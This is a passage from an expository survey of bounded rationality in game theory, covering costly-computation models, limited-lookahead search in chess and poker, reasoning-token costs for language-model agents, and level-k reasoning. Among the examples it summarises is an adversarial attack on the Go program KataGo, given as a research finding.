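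To save states, each machine runs part of this final cycle on states from the middle stretch, which its player picks at random. A reused state has to accept either move from the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could deviate there without punishment. Finding them would mean trying on the order of *k* possibilities. Each failed attempt sets off another *k*³ rounds of punishment, and the searching machine needs *k*³ extra states to get through them. The search therefore takes on the order of *k*⁴ states and isn't worthwhile if the charge per state is more than 12/*k*⁴. The charge also has to be low enough that no player prefers a tiny machine and permanent punishment. For the cycle above and *k* = 1,000, the machines have about a billion states, and the charge has to be between roughly 12 and 41 trillionths of a point per state.

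The cross therefore depends on the assumptions that players randomise neither over moves nor over machines, and that they will use any amount of extra memory for any gain in payoff, however small. Hernández and Solan note that a small penalty for memory changes nothing if players cannot randomise over machines. Randomising alone adds some new payoffs, although they do not know the full set. The assumption about memory is harder to defend. Rubinstein wrote in 1986 that a real trade-off might be more natural and that he used the tie-break mainly for simplicity. The construction with a billion states only proves that the payoffs are possible, and isn't a realistic forecast of play. In both models, players drop a punishment they never have to use, so Hernández and Solan's players go through theirs at the start.

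The results also depend on what counts as complexity. Rubinstein mentioned that the measure could include a machine's transitions, the rules for moving between states, as well as its states. Give and Take uses all its states but never uses the rule that keeps it in the Take state if the opponent refuses to give. A machine that alternates between taking and giving, whatever the opponent does, earns the same and has less to monitor. Its opponent can then average 1.5 by always defecting, so the pair is no longer in equilibrium. The same simplification undoes Showoff. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1990 that if players prefer machines with less monitoring as well as fewer states, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

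### Paying for running time

Counting states ignores the time a machine needs for each move. A chess program can be short and still run for days. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, therefore replaced automata with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. They attached the cost to the machine and its input together, because the same program may finish quickly on one input and slowly on another. Their Bayesian machine game has five parts:

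- a set of players and a set of machines they can choose from;
- a type for each player, which is the private information its machine receives as input;
- a probability distribution over the types, which all players know;
- a complexity function for each player, which gives a number for each combination of machine, input and random bits;
- a utility function *u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*) for each player *i*, which depends on everyone's types *t*, actions *a* and complexities *c*.

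The players choose their machines, chance draws the types, and each machine reads its input and some random bits and outputs an action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of machines such that no player can raise its expected utility by switching to another one. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or a combination of these. A player's utility may depend on the other players' complexities, so the framework also covers races. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a player who wants to solve a problem before a rival does.

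Their opening example has a single player, who receives a random odd number and may call it prime, call it composite, or pass. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing pays $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. If the calculation costs *k* dollars, the player is left with 2 − *k*, which beats the $1 for passing only when *k* is less than 1. In the formal version, the number has about 100 binary digits and a test costs $2, so passing is best. Guessing would be a mistake at this length, because about one odd number in 35 is prime and a player who always said "composite" would lose nearly $27 on average. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, however, primes are so rare that a blind "composite" pays more than passing, so a price on computation can lead a player to guess as well as to pass.

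### Games without an equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise without penalty. Halpern and Pass show that this guarantee disappears when randomising lowers a player's payoff. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, minus a penalty for the machine that chooses the move. The penalty is 1 if the machine always plays the same move and 2 if it randomises. Whatever the opponent does, randomising among several moves does no better on average than the best of those moves, and always playing that move carries a smaller penalty. So no player randomises in equilibrium. But two fixed moves cannot be in equilibrium either, because at least one player could switch to a move that wins. The same reasoning applies to matching pennies, and to any extra penalty for randomising, however small.

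The missing equilibrium matters little when the extra charge for randomising is small. If both players randomise evenly and the charge is a thousandth of a point, neither can gain more than that thousandth by changing its machine. Halpern and Pass also give conditions under which an exact equilibrium exists. One exists if computation carries no charge, there are finitely many types and actions, and a machine can compute the probabilities and payoffs. If computation does carry a charge, an exact equilibrium still exists when the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines and can randomise among them without charge, again with finitely many types and a computable game.

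A player who finds it hard to generate randomness can use a sequence that only looks random. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players change the direction of their serves too often for the directions to be independent random choices. In Halpern and Pass's model of this situation, the server draws a short random string and feeds it to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches the string into a long sequence no fast program can predict much better than chance. The receiver doesn't try to predict the serves, because the computation would lower its payoff by more than the tiny advantage would raise it.

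Randomness prepared in advance soon runs out against an opponent with unlimited memory and computation. But if the opponent has to make its predictions with a fast program, a short random string can keep the average payoff in matching pennies close to 0 over a long game. This depends on widely accepted conjectures, for instance that no fast program can factor the product of two large primes.

### Tit for tat and the cost of counting rounds

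Halpern and Pass also use their framework to explain why people cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They find the automaton explanations unsatisfactory because those equilibria rely on large machines and complicated strategies. In their version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets −5. Payoffs in round *m* are multiplied by δ^*m*. A machine that uses memory loses at least *α* from its payoff, while tit for tat loses nothing, because each machine receives the opponent's latest move as an input.

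Ignoring the charge for memory, the best response to tit for tat is again to defect only in the last round, *N*. This gains 2δ^*N*, but keeping track of the round number lowers the player's payoff by at least *α*, so the player gains nothing overall if *α* is at least 2δ^*N*. A machine without memory can defect earlier, but a defection in round *k* gains 2δ^*k* and then loses at least 6δ^(*k*+1) in the next round. It could also defect at random, hoping to hit the last round, but Halpern and Pass show that this loses on average if δ is above one half. Under these conditions on *α* and δ, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when *N* is greater than 2.

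With discounting, the charge can be very small if the game is long. For δ = 0.95 and 100 rounds, the minimum charge, 2δ^*N*, is about 0.012, while steady cooperation is worth about 57 in total. For ten rounds, the minimum is about 1.2. Without discounting, it is 2 however long the game lasts, because the gain from the last round is always 2.

Penalizing memory eliminates tit for tat in Rubinstein's game but supports it in Halpern and Pass's. This is partly because Rubinstein's game is endless and Halpern and Pass's has a last round, but the two models also count memory differently. Rubinstein's machines choose a move from their current state alone, so tit for tat needs a second state, which goes unused when everyone cooperates. Halpern and Pass's machines can read the other player's previous move without penalty, so tit for tat is penalized no more than always cooperating. If reading that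 move carried even a tiny penalty, a player facing tit for tat would avoid it by always cooperating, and the equilibrium would break down. Halpern and Pass state that their argument survives additional penalties only if machines as simple as tit for tat remain exempt.

The freedom to choose the costs is also a weakness of the framework. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that one can make any computable strategy the best choice by assigning high costs to all the others. They reply, correctly, that people do stay with inferior strategies because switching takes effort, but the framework predicts little until someone measures the costs independently. It would help to run an experiment they suggest, which shows players a counter with the number of rounds left and tests whether they then cooperate less. A language-model agent whose instructions include the round number already has such a counter, so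 the cost of counting gives it no reason to cooperate.

### Limits that grow with the problem

Cryptographers usually limit running time instead of deducting a penalty for it from a player's payoff. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) considers players whose programs must run in polynomial time, meaning that running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In the paper's main example, player 1 picks one of two options and seals the choice in an envelope. Player 2 then picks one of the same two options. If the choices differ, player 1 opens the envelope and wins 1. Otherwise player 1 loses 1.

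The players do not need an envelope if player 1 sends its choice in a coded form, called a commitment, and later reveals a key that proves what the choice was. Each commitment corresponds to only one choice, so a player 2 with unlimited computation could work out the choice and win every time, but a polynomial-time player 2 can do hardly better than guess. Player 1 can therefore secure an average payoff close to 0, the value of matching pennies, against the bounded opponent, but only −1, the game's pure maxmin, against the unbounded one.

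A best response may not exist in such a game, because for every program that tries to break the code, a slightly slower one may do slightly better. Halpern and colleagues therefore consider a sequence of games with longer and longer codes. They call a set of programs an equilibrium if no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time program. A negligible amount shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*, where *n* measures the length of the code. Under this definition, every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the coded version. An analyst can therefore study the strategies in the small game and the security of the code separately.

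### Reasoning tokens as the price

For agents built on language models, part of the cost of computation is the fee that providers charge per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The fee covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. In the 720 negotiation games of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), three models used roughly 70 to 80 per cent of their output tokens for reasoning that the opponent could not see. They used fewer tokens for this reasoning as the rounds went by.

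*SAGE* (2026) compares the payoffs and token use of several agents in three games. Its own agent starts from guidance about equilibrium play and then adapts to the opponent. It used about 10,800 tokens and five model calls per game, and had the highest average payoff in all three games among agents with budgets of around 10,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, for example, each game would cost about 11 cents, which is cheap for a contract negotiation but too much for a game played for pennies. Such comparisons show which agent earns the most on a given budget. A machine game would also subtract the cost of the tokens from each agent's payoff, to find which agents are still best responses to each other.

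The number of tokens a model uses to play a game well can depend on how the game is described, whereas an automaton for a given strategy has the same number of states under any description. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports tests in which models played noughts and crosses and Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, in both their usual form and a disguised one. Move quality was largely stable, but the models generally used many more tokens per move when the description was more complicated.

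One kind of compute can also substitute for another. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) presents a theory that counts model calls, context (the text a model can process at once), storage, communication and verification separately. For the computation it analyses, an agent that can hold *C* items in its context and has no lasting storage needs on the order of *n*/*C* times as many model calls for a problem of size *n*. If *n* is 100,000 and *C* is 1,000, the factor is about 100. A penalty on memory alone could therefore lead an agent to use less storage and make far more model calls.

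Rubinstein's and Halpern and Pass's models assume that whoever chooses the machine also bears its cost. A company that sells access to a language model, by contrast, earns more when the model computes more. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of computation as each provider's strategy in a competition for users. In its example, one provider can reach 70 per cent accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90 per cent at a cost of $1, and it adds a 25 per cent margin. A user who values each percentage point at 2 cents gains $1.09 from the cheap mode and $0.55 from the expensive one. The provider earns 6 cents from the cheap mode and 25 cents from the expensive one. Its only rival offers the user a gain of at most $0.38, so the provider can choose the expensive mode and still keep the user.

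Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this kind of market has an equilibrium in fixed choices, and they found it to be up to 19 per cent inefficient in their experiments. An agent that pays for its own tokens has a reason to think less than its opponent expects. If its provider sets the effort instead, the agent may think more than the stakes justify.

### Choosing the machine is free

The main objection to the machine-choice models is that they penalize players for running a machine but not for choosing it. Rubinstein acknowledged in 1986 that his model leaves out the computation needed to find the best rule, and Halpern and Pass leave it out too.

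The primality game shows how much computation this can hide. Suppose the player chooses a machine after seeing the number. One machine prints "prime" without doing any calculation, and another prints "composite". One of the two is right, so a player who can identify the best machine without any computation will pick it and answer in a single step. The calculation needed to choose between them is never counted. Halpern and Pass avoid this by making the player choose before chance draws the number. But a player in a particular chess position or negotiation already knows which problem it faces. Just counting the computation used to choose a machine doesn't solve this, because the player must then decide how to choose, which also takes computation.

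Halpern and Pass answer that their model suits players with enough experience to know how the machines behave, whether from trials or from theory. If players are unsure how long a program will run, the complexity function can depend on an unknown state of the world. The framework can also reduce a player's utility for finding or adopting a new machine. This would explain why a player might stay with a free, published protocol when a slightly better one would take work to find. They also sketch a different approach, in which a player starts with a few machines it understands. It can choose to think, which may produce new machines or better estimates of the old ones, and it acts once it believes it has enough good alternatives. This is close to Simon's idea of stopping at a satisfactory option.

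The appeal to experience works well for a company that tests several configurations of an agent on thousands of similar tasks before deploying one, but it is much less convincing when the agent meets an unfamiliar opponent. The approach with a thinking option fits that case better, but in the 2014 paper it is only a proposal, and it still needs a rule for when to stop. More recent models have the same gap. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), players choose prompts, the written instructions that a language model uses to work out its moves. An equilibrium is a pair of prompts that neither player wants to change. This definition leaves out the effort of finding a better prompt, which in practice can take a lot of trial and error.

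Current models are not good at deciding how much to compute. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied eight language models with a setting that controls how much they reason. When models chose their own setting from a task's description, they did not consistently do better than a random choice. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off could also be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 model calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

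A simple rule did better. The model started at the lowest reasoning setting and retried at the highest only if an external check showed it had failed. On a set of tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6 per cent of the time with this rule, compared with 83.0 per cent when it always used the highest setting, and the cost was 17.4 per cent lower. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. The rule is also hard to use against an opponent, because a player can seldom check whether a move was right before the other side replies, and usually can't take back a bad offer and try again with more reasoning.

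## Players who look only a few moves ahead

A chess program rarely knows whether a move wins when it plays it. It looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move that does best on that estimate. Limited lookahead is the most direct model of a bounded player, because the player applies the rules without error as far as it searches and guesses about everything beyond. Programmers measure the depth of a search, *d*, in plies, where one ply is one player's move. On each turn, the player does the following:

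1. List every legal move, every reply to it, and so on for *d* plies.
2. Score each position at depth *d* with an estimate, such as the balance of pieces. If the game ends sooner, use the real result.
3. Work back to the present position, taking the highest score wherever the player itself would move and the lowest wherever the opponent would. This rule is called minimax.
4. Play the move with the highest score, wait for the reply and start again.

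A player who searches to unlimited depth is doing backward induction and never needs to estimate a position's value. By Simon's figures, a chess position has about 32 legal moves, so a full search covers about a million positions at four plies and a billion at six. Search depth differs from the number of steps a player reasons about another player's reasoning, since even a two-ply search assumes that the opponent will find the reply that is best by the player's own estimate.

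### A trap one ply too deep

Suppose a strong player can either take a draw or set a trap for an opponent who searches two plies. If the strong player sets the trap, the opponent can take a piece or wait, and the strong player then has two replies. Scores are from the opponent's side, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| Searcher's move | Strong player's reply | Estimate after two plies | Result after the searcher's best third ply |
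|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Surround | 0.3 | −1 |
| Take | Retreat | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wait | Defend | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wait | Attack | 0.2 | 1 |

The searcher assumes the reply that is worse for it in each case, so it values taking at 0.3 and waiting at 0.1, and it takes. The strong player then surrounds, and the searcher's next search finds that every move now loses. A three-ply search would have valued taking at −1 and waiting at 1.

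Setting this trap loses against anyone who searches three plies. If the opponent is a two-ply searcher with probability *q*, the strong player's average score from setting the trap is 2*q* − 1, which is better than the draw only if *q* is above one half. A strong player who relies on minimax never sets the trap, because minimax assumes the opponent will make the best reply. To see a reason to set it, the player needs an opponent model, a representation of how this particular opponent chooses its moves.

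*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives a similar example from noughts and crosses, where a reply that loses to a perfect player wins against an opponent with a known weakness. This reply also becomes worthwhile when the probability that the opponent has the weakness reaches one half. Some traps carry no such risk. A player who knows that the opponent answers a corner opening badly can open in the corner and still draw against perfect play.

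Top chess players may also gain from moves that are not objectively best. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) used a chess engine to estimate how many points players lost through mistakes. In elite games, Bobby Fischer lost 0.75 points per game and Magnus Carlsen 0.66, yet they scored the same on a measure that combines mistakes with results. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents, although we cannot tell from the data whether he intended this.

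### When some information is hidden

Minimax needs a value for each position it reaches, but Brown, Sandholm and Amos explain in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that positions in games with hidden information have no well-defined value of their own. In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a bad hand, so a search has to account for the player's strategy across all the hands it might hold.

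*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) models a rational player with unlimited computation against an opponent who looks only *k* plies ahead. At each decision, the limited player weights all the situations it cannot tell apart by their probability, given the rational player's strategy. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, based on estimates of the positions *k* plies later. It plans its own moves within those *k* plies, but may change the plan when it reaches those moves and can search further.

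In the model, the rational player knows the opponent's estimate for every position, how the opponent chooses between moves that look equally good, and the value of *k*. The rational player also commits to a strategy first, and the limited player takes that strategy into account. Kroer and Sandholm prefer this setup to a Nash equilibrium because finding an equilibrium would require the limited player to reason about the whole game.

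The rational player can compute its best strategy in polynomial time if the limited player faces no hidden information, looks one ply ahead, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or to the rational player's disadvantage. The estimates alone then determine which moves look best to the limited player, so the rational player can list those moves and plan for them.

If the limited player looks two plies ahead, its choice also depends on what the rational player would do next, so the rational player has to work out its own strategy and the opponent's response together. Kroer and Sandholm prove that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The problem is also NP-hard if the limited player cannot tell some situations apart. It is NP-hard too if the limited player breaks ties in the rational player's favour, because the rational player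 then has to find the best combination of tie-breaks. Even a polynomial-time algorithm would help little in chess, because its running time is measured against the size of the whole game tree.

These are worst-case results, but in practice Kroer and Sandholm's program was also limited to small games. It solved a three-card poker game with 55 positions in under 0.2 seconds and a two-round game with 199 positions mostly in under 2 seconds. It failed to solve a game with 1,935 positions within two hours.

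### What depth and accuracy are worth

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) measures the rational player's winnings in the two smaller games. The limited player's estimates are equilibrium values with random errors added, and the errors accumulate with distance from the end of the game. Each player puts in 1 before the deal. The table shows the rational player's average winnings per game when it knows the estimates almost exactly.

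| Typical error | Two-round poker, 1 ply | Two-round poker, 2 plies | Three-card poker, 1 ply | Three-card poker, 2 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Against perfect play, the rational player would get about 0 in the two-round game and −0.06 in the three-card game. In the two-round game, searching a second ply cuts the limited player's losses roughly in half at every level of error. In the three-card game, it almost eliminates the losses when the estimates are good but does not reduce them when the estimates are bad.

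Kroer and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the rational player knows the opponent's estimates exactly, so they also computed strategies that allow for uncertainty about those estimates. In the two-round game with errors of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.5 reduced the winnings against a one-ply player only from 1.35 to 1.15. Against a two-ply player, an uncertainty of just 0.1 reduced them from 0.67 to 0.05. A rough model is therefore enough to exploit a very shallow player, but exploiting a slightly deeper one requires a precise model.

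Ignoring the uncertainty can make a strategy do much worse than expected. In a patrol game where the uncertainty was about the opponent's payoffs, a strategy that assumed exact knowledge had an expected score of 0.84 but could score as little as 0.47. A more cautious strategy scored 0.67 for every error tested.

A limited player can also suffer an arbitrarily large loss even when its estimates are exact equilibrium values. The 2015 conference version of *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* gives an example based on a part of the game that nobody reaches in equilibrium. A mistake there doesn't reduce the rational player's equilibrium payoff, so an equilibrium may include a terrible move by the rational player in that part. The limited player's estimate is based on that move, so it heads for a position that looks very good, and the rational player then plays a better move.

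Searching deeper can make play worse, an effect researchers call lookahead pathology. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), earlier work found it mostly in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and estimates that take only a few values. It is rare in real games, although some chess endings and similar sub-games may show it. The 2015 version of the poker study reported that two-ply players did worse than one-ply players in the two-round game when errors did not accumulate, but the 2020 revision reports that one-ply players did worse at low error levels and about the same at high ones.

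### Exploiting mistakes beyond one's own search

Kroer and Sandholm's rational player can search the whole game, which no real player can do in a large game. Poker programs such as Pluribus search to a fixed depth and then let each opponent choose among a few ready-made strategies for the rest of the game. This protects them against strong opponents, but because they assume good play after the depth limit, they don't account for any mistakes an opponent makes there.

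Milec and colleagues replace the ready-made strategies with a model of the actual opponent. A setting between 0 and 1 is the assumed probability that the model is right, and the program plans for a perfect opponent with the remaining probability. They tested the method on a game of battleships with a two-by-two board and one single-cell ship, against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left corner last. When the older method looked one or two opposing moves ahead, it won only 25 per cent of games, no more than it could guarantee against perfect play. It had to look three opposing moves ahead to put its ship in that corner. The new method put its ship there when looking only one opposing move ahead, and it won every game.

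In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with 1,935 positions, the new method raised average winnings from 1 to 4.2 against one predictable opponent and from 1 to 2.3 against another. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, it raised them only from 2.48 to 2.54. The method therefore helps most when the opponent makes consistent mistakes late in the game. Someone must also supply the opponent model. With only two ready-made strategies in Leduc, the method could not be made fully safe against a perfect opponent, a kind of risk that usually comes with exploiting an opponent.

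### How much strength search buys

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings is used to predict results. A player rated *D* points higher should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. This average is 0.64 for a lead of 100 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400.

Many modern programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising moves further than unpromising ones, so the number of searches per move is a better measure of their computation than a single depth. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) trained a small neural network for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors and tested it with different amounts of search.

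| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

With 1,000 searches, the program would score about 94 per cent against a copy limited to 100. After the last tenfold increase, it would score only about 69 per cent against a copy with a tenth of its searches. Some of this decline may come from running more searches in parallel at the two largest budgets, since parallel searches cannot use each other's results.

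*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) associates ten times the computing power with 242 more Elo points in chess programs from 1957 to 2019. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's computing power would score about 60 per cent. Program designs also improved over that period, so the figure probably overstates the effect of computing power alone. An older estimate in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) is that searching one extra ply adds about 200 points.

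The gain is larger in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* and found that ten times the training computation added about 500 points until play was nearly perfect. A player with twice as much computation won about two thirds of its games. Jones notes that the win rate would be the same if that player simply drew twice as many random numbers as its opponent and the highest number won. Ten times more training also made up for about fifteen times less search per move.

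In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar rule for independent attempts at a problem. The best of *n* attempts beats the best of *m* with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), so ten times as many attempts are worth exactly 400 points. They measured four language-model agents against this benchmark on 14 open-ended programming and research tasks, using up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but all eventually gained less. On one packing puzzle, splitting the budget across three sessions was worth 264 points more than one long session. These tasks have no opponent, so the results measure how well agents find solutions, not how well they would play against each other.

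### Weak players who beat strong ones

Elo ratings assume that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. A blind spot can break this rule. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo.

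The program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo usually gives itself a winning chance of more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until a single move before. The attacker used 600 searches per move throughout and won these shares of its games:

| KataGo's searches per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
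| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but with 4,096 searches KataGo is already far better than any human. More search helps because it can reveal the capture earlier, but the search still relies on the same faulty estimate for every position it doesn't follow to the end. Ten million searches can also take more than an hour per move.

The attacker had the advantage of preparing against one fixed opponent. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and they used about 14 per cent as much computation as had gone into training it. During its own search, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, as if KataGo did not search. This took much less computation than running KataGo's full search for every simulated reply, and it worked well enough. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, later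 learned the attacker's strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) objects that an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, won only because of an unusual scoring rule. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to their ring attack, which they developed against a version of KataGo that could no longer make this mistake.

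The developer then added ring positions to KataGo's training, which stopped the original attacker. After further training, the attacker's win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 searches. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a later attacker won 56 per cent of its games against a newer KataGo at 65,536 searches. An overseer who knows only two agents' ratings could therefore predict the wrong winner if one has trained specifically against the other.

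### Depth in written reasoning

A language-model agent has a clear search depth if it runs a chess engine at a fixed depth. If it plans by writing, the length of its text is a poor measure of how far ahead it looks. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025) defines "planning depth" as the number of steps a model generates per move and reports more than 250 steps for some moves in this Vietnamese board game, but a model could write that many steps about a single ply.

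In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board and used another model to turn 9,696 pieces of written reasoning into search trees. The 14 models they analysed looked between 1.00 and 3.48 plies ahead on average, compared with 4 to 6 for people. The comparison is rough because earlier researchers inferred the human depths from people's moves rather than from written reasoning. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After controlling for this, Chen and colleagues found that looking deeper made no significant difference.

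They then tested whether the deeper lines of play the language models wrote out affected their choice of move. One statistical model worked back from the ends of those lines with minimax, and another scored only the positions directly after each candidate move. The shallower model predicted the moves better for every language model. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the minimax model alone. Removing selected paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the choice depended mostly on the shallow part.

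The deepest line these models write out therefore overstates the depth that affects their choice of move. In the trap above, such a model might write out the loss at the third ply and still take the piece. The study covers only models that reveal their full reasoning, including older ones such as DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may make better use of what they write. A more direct test is to give an agent positions where the best move changes with each extra ply of lookahead and see which move it plays.

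## Level-k thinking: players who stop reasoning about each other

A limited-lookahead player may misjudge a position, while a level-k player may misjudge its opponent. The model starts from a level-0 player, who chooses a move without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If *a*(*k*) is the move of a level-*k* player and BR stands for "best response to", then

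*a*(*k*) = BR(*a*(*k* − 1)) for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

The modeller has to supply the starting point *a*(0), known as the anchor.

The standard example is a guessing game for a large group. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2, and the next two levels guess 14.8 and 9.9. The guesses approach 0, but no finite level reaches it. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0.

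The 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, has two players and simpler arithmetic. Each player asks for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20. A level-1 player undercuts this by asking for 19 and expects 39 points, level 2 asks for 18, and so on down to level 9, which asks for 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so level 10 asks for 20 again. In equilibrium, players randomise over 15 to 20, and 70 per cent of their requests are for 15, 16 or 17. Alaoui and Penta (*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, 2014) used a version of this game in an experiment partly because the level-0 anchor hardly matters, since asking for 19 is the best response both to a player who always asks for 20 and to one who picks at random.

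### Responding to a mixture of levels

A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to believe about a large group. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of players at level *m* is

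*f*(*m*) = e^(−*τ*) *τ*^*m* / *m*!

where *τ* is the average level. Camerer and his co-authors suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess for *τ*, and *General Social Agents* (2025) uses that value as a benchmark for 1,500 games without earlier human data. It puts 22 per cent of players at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and the rest higher.

A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1, and scales their shares up to 40 and 60 per cent. In the guessing game it expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so it guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. A level-3 player guesses 23.9 instead of 14.8. Extra steps of reasoning change the guess less here because even a deep reasoner expects many players to reason only a few steps. In the 11–20 game with random level-0 players, level 3 asks for 18, like level 2, because it expects more opponents to ask for 19 than for 18.

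### Telling noise from shallow reasoning

People also make plain mistakes. Quantal response models assume that players choose better moves more often, but not always. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff from move *a*, the player chooses it with probability

P(*a*) = e^(*λu*(*a*)) / Σ e^(*λu*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all available moves *b*. The precision *λ* measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At *λ* = 0 the player picks at random, and as *λ* grows it approaches a best response. Suppose there are two moves, payoffs are in cents and *λ* is 0.2. The player then picks the better move 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 5 cents more, and 98 per cent of the time if it is worth 20 cents more.

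In a quantal response equilibrium, all players respond in this noisy way to each other's noisy play, with no limit on how far they reason. Noise and shallow reasoning are therefore separate limitations, and a level-2 player can have only the second.

Noise spreads choices over many moves, and mistakes that lose little payoff are the most common. Shallow reasoning instead produces the same wrong move repeatedly, and that move shifts predictably when the rules change. If the target in the guessing game becomes half the average, for example, level-1 and level-2 guesses should move from 33.3 and 22.2 to 25 and 12.5.

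This test needs a game in which different levels choose different moves. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, formalize this requirement and show that a common bargaining game fails it. Two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims 3 items out of 10, level 1 claims the other 7 and level 2 claims 3 again, so an observer cannot tell level 2 from level 0. Matching pennies has only two moves, so it can distinguish at most two levels.

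### What people do

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds, with a prize of about $13 per round. The target was half the average in three groups, two thirds in four and four thirds in three. In the first round, nobody in the groups with a target below the average guessed 0. The mean guess was 27 when the target was half the average and 37 when it was two thirds. In both cases, almost half the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and only 6 to 10 per cent were at level 3 or beyond. With a target of two thirds, the best guess would have been about 25, so a player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

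These guesses could also come from different reasoning. A player might rule out every number above 66.7, since two thirds of the average can never be higher, and assume the others choose at random from the remaining numbers. That player expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, the same as a level-2 player.

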